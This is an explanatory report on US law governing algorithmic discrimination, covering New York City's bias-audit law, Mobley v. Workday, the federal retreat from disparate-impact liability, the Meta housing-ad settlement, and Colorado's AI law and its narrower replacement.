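New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, a phrase the department's rules define narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

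The law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview and a work sample 30% each, but not if all three count equally. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

An employer that uses covered software needs a bias audit no more than a year old. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the rules still allow the company to choose and pay the auditor, a conflict of interest that also affects the White House accord. In the city's example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor the data.

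The rules prescribe the calculations but leave many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists three: how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Before using the software, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, which it can do by posting a statement on its website. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes this as a right to opt out.

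The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use counts as a separate violation, so 30 days with an unaudited tool could cost up to $44,000 ($500 + 29 × $1,500). Failing to notify applicants is a further violation.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.60. When software scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants.

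The auditor calculates these ratios for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The difference should also be too large for chance to explain easily. With 100 men and 100 women, the difference between rates of 50% for men and 30% for women passes the usual statistical test (z = 2.9, where 1.96 is enough). With ten of each, the same rates would mean five men and three women, and the difference would not pass (z = 0.9).

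One of the city's worked examples shows how much a single selection can change the ratio for a small group. The software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if, like this one, it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's numbers and explain the omission.

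Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that software must meet. In another of the city's examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit" and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking this law. Applicants could still sue under other laws against discrimination, and the published figure might help them.

The audit also doesn't check whether the software is good at picking employees. Software that selected applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that auditors should ask who chose what a system predicts, and why. Its main example is an American health algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on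 others with comparable illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. An auditor of "culture fit" software in New York doesn't have to ask what culture fit means or whether the job requires it.

### How pooling hides bias

A vendor often sells the same kind of software for many different jobs. Suppose it screens applicants for a warehouse job and an accounting job, with these results:

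| Job | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Accounting | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.50 (men) |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, although a woman who wants the warehouse job has half a man's chance of passing.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme version of this in real data. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records cover about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions. The data agreement barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing the research.

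Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers probably rejected most of the others without looking at their applications, since each position attracted 2,404 applications on average.

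Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results and found no problem.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. For Black applicants, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant difference. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of 883 positions and 15% of applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at these positions as often as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

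Testing hundreds of positions is bound to turn up some large gaps by chance. The researchers corrected for this, and without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown a problem for Black applicants. They may still have missed cases, because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race. They found these gaps even though pymetrics had tried to make each model fair.

The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, so its findings may not apply to other hiring software, such as software that reads CVs. A low ratio is grounds for an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer may be able to justify the selection method. The data end before New York began enforcing its law, so the study doesn't show that any particular audit there was wrong.

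It does show a weakness in the city's rules, which let an employer rely on an audit of several employers' pooled data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the software. In the city's example, the auditor appears to merge all the data into one table. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, as federal guidelines on discrimination already do. The city had a reason to allow pooling, because a small employer may not have enough applicants for a meaningful test. But a vendor with millions of applicants doesn't have this problem, and its auditor could easily publish the ratios for the worst individual positions alongside the pooled ones.

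The study also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so somebody who did badly once could be turned down by one employer after another. Impact ratios would not detect this, because it can happen to people of any race or sex.

### How many employers comply

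For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and transparency notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't mean that more than 90% of employers were breaking the law, because some may not use such software and others may have decided that it plays only a minor part in the decision. When a careers page has no audit, readers can't tell whether the employer is one of these or is breaking the law. An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because publishing the ratio makes a lawsuit more likely.

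The documents seem of little use to applicants even when they exist. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them.

### The comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a report on the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

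The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, with complaints about hiring software. Of these calls, 75% went to the wrong place and never reached the department. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

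The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how companies posted the results. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

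These 17 are potential violations that the department has not confirmed. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so they were presumably among the more conscientious employers. The review could not find any employer that used covered software and published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had to rely on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is not very convincing, because the department's complaints line didn't work. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, checks on whether companies renew their audits each year, and more use of the technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate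 all of the potential violations that the comptroller had found.

Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) also warns employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. The risk depends on whether the department looks for violations, which it has largely declined to do.

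Illinois and Connecticut have chosen other methods. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated an employer's use of AI as a civil-rights violation if it has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the software. Connecticut's new law relies on notices to applicants and doesn't require an audit, but its courts may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives employers some reason to test thoroughly, whereas in New York a weak audit is enough if it meets the formal requirements.

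### *Mobley v. Workday*

An applicant who suspects discrimination can also go to court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools.

Discrimination suits over hiring normally target the employer. Mobley argues that the vendor is itself liable because its software did the screening. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, has accepted this as a legal possibility, ruling that Workday can count as an employer because it performs a task that its clients would otherwise do themselves. If the theory holds, applicants could bring one case about a pattern that no single employer can see. Employers could still be liable too. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Sarah Bana, one of the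 researchers behind the pymetrics study, who says the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor", but adds that it probably depends on the vendor.

The case has moved slowly, and the rulings so far concern which claims may proceed. According to HR Dive, Lin held earlier in 2026 that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal law against age discrimination. On 22 June she let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed. Workday had objected that many of the applicants and jobs were outside the state, but according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood), it was enough that Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from its California headquarters. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) points out that this allows claims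 by older job seekers across the country.

In the same order, Lin allowed a disability claim by a woman with asthma and a history of cancer, who attributes her rejections to screening that detected medical leave and treatment. Lin dismissed the plaintiffs' racial discrimination claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California*. The main remaining claims therefore concern age and disability, which New York's audits don't cover. On 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

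Private lawsuits have become more important as the federal government narrows its use of disparate impact, including through a Justice Department opinion in 2026. In principle, a plaintiff can demand internal documents that an applicant in New York would never see. But on 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. One argument for the ruling is that companies might stop testing if every result could be used against them. But the plaintiffs will have to show bias without seeing the tests Workday has already run.

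## US civil-rights agencies: how the executive narrowed the test for discrimination

The plaintiffs in the Workday case have to find their own evidence. A federal agency can investigate and demand an employer's records before suing, so companies have more reason to fear an agency than a single rejected applicant. Until early 2025, several agencies were using these powers against discriminatory software. Since then, the Trump administration has largely stopped them from pursuing disparate-impact cases.

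### What the agencies did with existing law

In their joint statement of April 2024, the Department of Justice and its partner agencies took the position that existing civil-rights and consumer laws apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. They announced no new rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already warned lenders that using a complex or opaque model does not excuse breaking the law, and that they must give accurate and specific reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, had published two guides to hiring software, one on disability and one on how software can have a disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

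In its best-known case against hiring software, the EEOC accused iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online, of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant noticed after applying twice with different dates of birth and getting an interview only with the later date. In August 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants, without admitting wrongdoing. This was a disparate treatment case because the alleged rule explicitly used age, and the later policy changes would not have prevented the case.

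### The Meta settlement

The Justice Department's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, was harder to resolve because much of it concerned software that predicts which users will respond to an ad. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the suit, filed in June 2022, as the US government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

The government alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected traits, and offered a tool that used those traits to find people resembling an advertiser's existing audience. The government also objected to how Meta's software chose which members of the target audience saw an ad. A landlord could target an ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly people of one race.

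Meta settled at once. It paid a $115,054 penalty. This was the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, but a negligible sum for the company. Meta also stopped using the matching tool for housing ads and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System", which compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it.

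Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the calculation. An impression is one display of an ad. For each group, the system takes the group's share of all ad impressions in the eligible audience over the previous 30 days, and then its share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring minus signs:

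variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, while the ad's impressions are 10% Black, 15% Hispanic, 65% white and 10% other. The differences are 10, 5, 15 and 0 percentage points, which add up to 30, and the variance is half of that, or 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible audience.

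Users tell Meta their sex, but Meta estimates their race from surnames, postcodes and census statistics. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) presents this method as a way to protect users' privacy. When the variance is too high, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids in the automatic auctions that determine which ad a user sees. It can bid more for users in groups that have seen the ad too little, or less for those in groups that have seen it too much.

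In January 2023 the two sides agreed on the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit:

| Limit | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

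The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department had to approve it. Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse figures for each ad, and Guidehouse recalculated the variances and compared them with the targets. Guidehouse had strong formal powers, since Meta had to provide any information it needed and the court would settle disputes, according to the Justice Department's announcement. But it ran no test ads and worked from totals that Meta had compiled, as Imana and colleagues point out, so it could find mistakes in the arithmetic much more easily than in the data.

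Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical test ads and switched the system on for one ad in each pair by labelling it as a housing ad. The ads were for things like golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta might have rejected a real housing ad without the label. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

This comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads run with the system on, and those ads are likely to be close to their own average. But the effect is visible even without the estimate, since Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair-product ad without the system and 43–44% with it.

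On average, the system also cut the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. The settlement allowed this because it set no minimum number of people an ad should reach. It also calculated variance from views rather than people, so if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.

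Meta could also have met the 81% target for race while ignoring the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. The researchers don't claim that Meta did this, but Guidehouse had no instruction to look for it.

In 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets didn't apply. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result without the system. They repeated the test with only one ad and three audiences, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that Meta did more under a binding target than on its own initiative.

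The court's supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. The page therefore doesn't show whether Meta met its targets in the final year and a half, or how the supervision ended.

### The sequence of change

The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025, a week after President Trump took office. In April he signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop that theory of liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*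 (2026).

A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, but he can influence which cases the agencies bring and which regulations they keep. The agencies then went through the regulations one area at a time:

- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, objected that people could challenge neutral policies without any evidence of intent, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*.
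- In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its regulations on disparate impact in housing. Courts would then have to decide such cases without them, as Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) opposed the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) pointed out that the housing department had already announced it would not enforce such claims.
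- On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule that removed disparate impact from its regulations on lending. The rule took effect on 21 July.
- On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. On 12 June it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact liability either, as the lawyers de Kervor and Levine report.

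### The constitutional argument

EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked for the first opinion in February. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court reads as a promise of equal treatment, not equal results. It argues that almost any job requirement will exclude more of one group than of another. If an employer risks a lawsuit whenever this happens, the safest course is to adjust decisions until the racial figures look right. The government would then be pressing employers to discriminate by race, which it may not do itself.

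The office's main example is a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, on which white candidates did better than others. The fire department discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination because the department lacked a strong basis for thinking it would lose such a suit. In 2015 the court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In 2026 the court narrowed the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

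From these rulings, the office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect hidden intent. It therefore reads three limits into Title VII:

- The employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, criminal-background checks, SAT scores and similar requirements are related to the job.
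- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the difference between groups.
- The applicant must also identify an alternative that has less disparate impact and works equally well, taking its cost into account.

The concerns about quotas and paperwork are reasonable. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact must normally justify it with a validation study showing that the test measures something the job requires. The office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study, which is a lot to ask of a small firm.

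But the office's reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established the doctrine. The Supreme Court barred the company from requiring a high-school education or a general intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court held that good intentions were no excuse. The office now lists high-school graduation and aptitude tests among the requirements it presumes lawful. It answers that Duke Power had segregated its workforce, so there was at least a serious risk of hidden intent. That may be true, but the court did not base its ruling on that risk.

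Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, requiring the employer to demonstrate that a practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The office takes "necessity" to include whatever is convenient or helpful, which is a considerable stretch. The New Haven case also supports both sides, since the court stopped an employer from overreacting to racial statistics without having to abolish disparate impact.

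De Kervor and Levine make the broader objection that the two opinions are part of an attempt to reverse the progress of the civil rights movement.

### Software without intent

The office's approach matters especially for algorithms, because there is often nobody whose intent a court could examine. The employer and the vendor may both be unaware of the pattern the software has picked up.

Suppose a warehouse's hiring software learns that employees with long commutes tend to resign sooner. It marks down applicants from distant districts, where most of the city's Black applicants live. Under the EEOC's guidelines, the company would need a validation study. Under the office's reading, it could reply that it wants to avoid resignations and that commute length is a reasonable guide. The applicants would then need to find another method that rejects fewer Black people, predicts resignations equally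 well and costs no more. The vendor could look for one by retraining the software with different data, but applicants can't do this without access to the software. The ruling in the Workday case shows that even the results of a company's own tests can be hard to get.

The opinion also makes testing for bias legally awkward, and Bloomberg Government reports that it complicates employers' decisions about whether to continue testing. The office objects that employers often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it, so the guidelines make them think about race in nearly every decision. With software, the same difficulty is a reason to do the study, because otherwise nobody will notice the adverse impact.

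Correcting a bias may be legally riskier than measuring it. According to the office, even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor that adjusts its hiring model to narrow a racial gap, as pymetrics did, might fit this description. Meta's system for housing ads might also fit if a court applied the same reasoning to housing, even though the Justice Department had required Meta to build it.

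VerBruggen (2026), in *The Future of Disparate Impact*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a test designed for algorithms. VerBruggen finds the office's opinion persuasive but accepts that software can discriminate in ways that don't fit the idea of intent. He also takes seriously the worry on the political right that employers could use software to introduce racial preferences quietly. Under his proposal, someone who challenges an algorithm would have to show one of two things:

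- The algorithm relies on factors that have no reasonable relationship to the job.
- It distorts a particular job-related factor so that the factor stands in for a protected trait.

His example of such a distortion is software that gives degrees from historically Black colleges oddly low scores compared with degrees from similar colleges of equal quality. The employer could still defend the scores, for instance by showing that those colleges have weak programmes in the relevant subject. A correlation between a qualification and race would not be enough on its own to show a distortion.

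VerBruggen would also require software that people can audit and understand. Employers would have to tell applicants which traits the software measures, why those traits matter for the job and what information it uses. He admits this would make the software somewhat less accurate and efficient. Employers that audited their systems in advance would get some protection from lawsuits.

This test suits software better than the office's does, because an applicant could win without proving what anyone intended. It would still catch much less than a comparison of selection rates. In the pymetrics data, a low impact ratio at one position would count for nothing by itself. Applicants would have to show that a particular game had nothing to do with the job, or that the software was using it as a stand-in for race. They couldn't do this without the transparency rules, so the two-part test would help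 them little if a government adopted it alone. New York's experience is also a reason to be careful with the protection for audits, since an employer there can satisfy the law with a weak audit.

### What did not change

The wording of Title VII has not changed, and the opinion is not a court ruling. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* treats it as binding only on the EEOC, while VerBruggen describes it as a limit on the executive branch generally. A later administration can withdraw the opinion.

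Workers can still sue employers for disparate impact under Title VII (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). They must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but they don't have to win there. They have probably lost a public investigator willing to pursue the claim for them. Crowell & Moring expects challenges to the doctrine based on the Justice Department's arguments, so the opinion may affect private cases too.

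Private lawsuits can't replace agency enforcement under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue to enforce the law's disparate-impact regulations. When the Justice Department deleted its regulations, it therefore ended this enforcement against the police forces and other bodies it funds. In credit, private plaintiffs can still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, a question the Supreme Court has never decided, but they can no longer cite the bureau's regulation in support.

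The office explicitly left age discrimination out of its opinion on Title VII, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. This matters for the Workday case, which is partly about age discrimination. Judge Lin has allowed that case to continue since the opinion was issued. In late October, VerBruggen still thought it was unclear how courts would apply discrimination law to algorithms.

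The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that plaintiffs can also still rely on state law. For example, the Illinois law on employers' use of AI still applies. But the federal government has also begun to contest such laws, and the Justice Department has gone to court over Colorado's.

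## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination: passed, delayed, challenged and replaced

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Two years later, before the law had taken effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that mainly requires companies to tell people when software has influenced a decision about them.

### What the 2024 law required

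Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was broader than New York City's law, which covers only hiring and promotion. The Colorado law covered decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. An AI system counted as "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making it. The law required the system's developer and its "deployer" (the business or public body using it) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whereas New York City's law prescribes a calculation.

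The law defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" on people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). This covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Because the definition included the word "unlawful", a company could probably still have defended a gap between groups if other discrimination laws allowed it.

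"Reasonable care" doesn't tell a company much about what to do, so the law added specific duties, which Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists:

- Developers had to tell deployers what a system was for, how they had trained it and which risks they knew of. They also had to publish information on how they tested for discrimination and reduced it.
- Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year. An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system could harm and what the deployer is doing about it.
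- Deployers had to notify people that they were using such a system and explain its part in the decision.
- Companies had to report known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination to the state's attorney general. Developers had 90 days from the discovery, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

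The reports to Colorado's attorney general might have helped with a problem that New York never solved. New York City relies on complaints from applicants, who see only their own rejections, whereas Colorado's reports would have come from companies, which can see everybody's results. A company that never looks for discrimination has nothing to report, but the yearly assessments would have made it harder to avoid looking. Companies would still have assessed themselves, because the law didn't require an external audit.

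### From signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis criticised the law even as he signed it. He said it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators tried to amend it and couldn't agree. In a special session in August 2025 they managed only to postpone it from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A working group that Polis had set up proposed a replacement in March 2026, and events then moved quickly:

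- On 9 April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court to stop the law.
- On 24 April, the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, and the court let it in.
- On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered Weiser not to enforce the law for the time being.
- On 14 May, Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

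McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports that the April order blocked the state from enforcing the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that Weiser had asked for the order himself, in a joint motion with xAI and the Justice Department. The three parties told the court that legislators might soon change the law. The judge didn't decide whether the law was constitutional, and no court had done so when the state repealed it.

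Weiser presumably saw little point in defending a law that might not last until summer. He would also have had to explain his own earlier criticism of it. xAI's complaint cited him, Polis and other Colorado Democrats who had pressed for delay, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026).

### What the replacement keeps

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences an important decision about a person. It drops most of the earlier law's duties to prevent discrimination but keeps most of its duties to inform.

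| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None, but older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | None |
| Information for deployers | Purpose, training, known risks, work against bias | Intended and harmful uses, types of training data, known limits, instructions |
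| Notice of the software's use | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, a way to challenge the decision | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

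The warehouse software described earlier marks down job applicants with long commutes and so rejects many Black applicants. Under the 2024 law, the vendor and the warehouse would both have had to take reasonable care to prevent this. Under the 2026 law, a rejected Black applicant can learn that software played a part and that it used her address. She can correct the address if it is wrong, but this doesn't help her because the address is accurate. She has no right to have the score corrected, and neither company has to find out how other Black applicants did.

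She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software, must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply accept the score. A review could help her, but it won't reveal a pattern of discrimination, because each reviewer sees one case. Human reviewers can also add discrimination of their own, as the student-grant checks in the Netherlands showed.

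In some respects the new law is stricter. It has no exemption for small businesses, and it removes the protection for companies that follow a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). It also applies when the software's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. It would therefore probably cover an employer that gives equal weight to a score, an interview and a work sample, which New York's law does not.

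The law also makes clear that a vendor can share liability under Colorado's discrimination laws if a client used the software as the vendor intended. Derek Mobley, by contrast, has had to argue for years that Workday can be liable at all. Under the Colorado law, courts must divide the fault between vendor and client. The law also voids contract clauses that make the client pay for the vendor's own discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to check their contracts for such clauses.

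Other provisions leave large gaps. The act exempts the insurance business of insurers that follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms, and it exempts most health-care organisations for everything except employment. It covers decisions about public benefits, but the state's Department of Law says it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A benefits office that used a risk model like the Dutch one would therefore have no duties under the act.

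Legislators gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. That won't pay for many investigations. The department has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which would rarely include software that discriminates without anyone's knowledge. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that such a statement doesn't bind the attorney general later. It also asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations.

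The department adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. A company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### The free-speech argument

xAI's main claim is that the 2024 law violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The company treats Grok's answers as its own speech and says that compliance would have meant "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model" to suit Colorado's views on fairness. It also objects to having to publish statements about its work against bias. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, names two Supreme Court cases on which xAI relies. One concerned social media companies' choice of which posts to show, and the other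 a Colorado web designer who didn't want to make wedding websites for same-sex couples.

The argument is plausible for a chatbot that answers questions about history or politics, but much weaker for the decisions the law covered. A program that ranks job applicants is carrying out a step in hiring, and discrimination law has long applied to hiring even though employers use words to do it. The law could have covered Grok if an employer used it to rank CVs, and xAI might then have had to change a general-purpose model because of that one use. A court could have dealt with that problem without striking down the rules for ordinary hiring and lending software.

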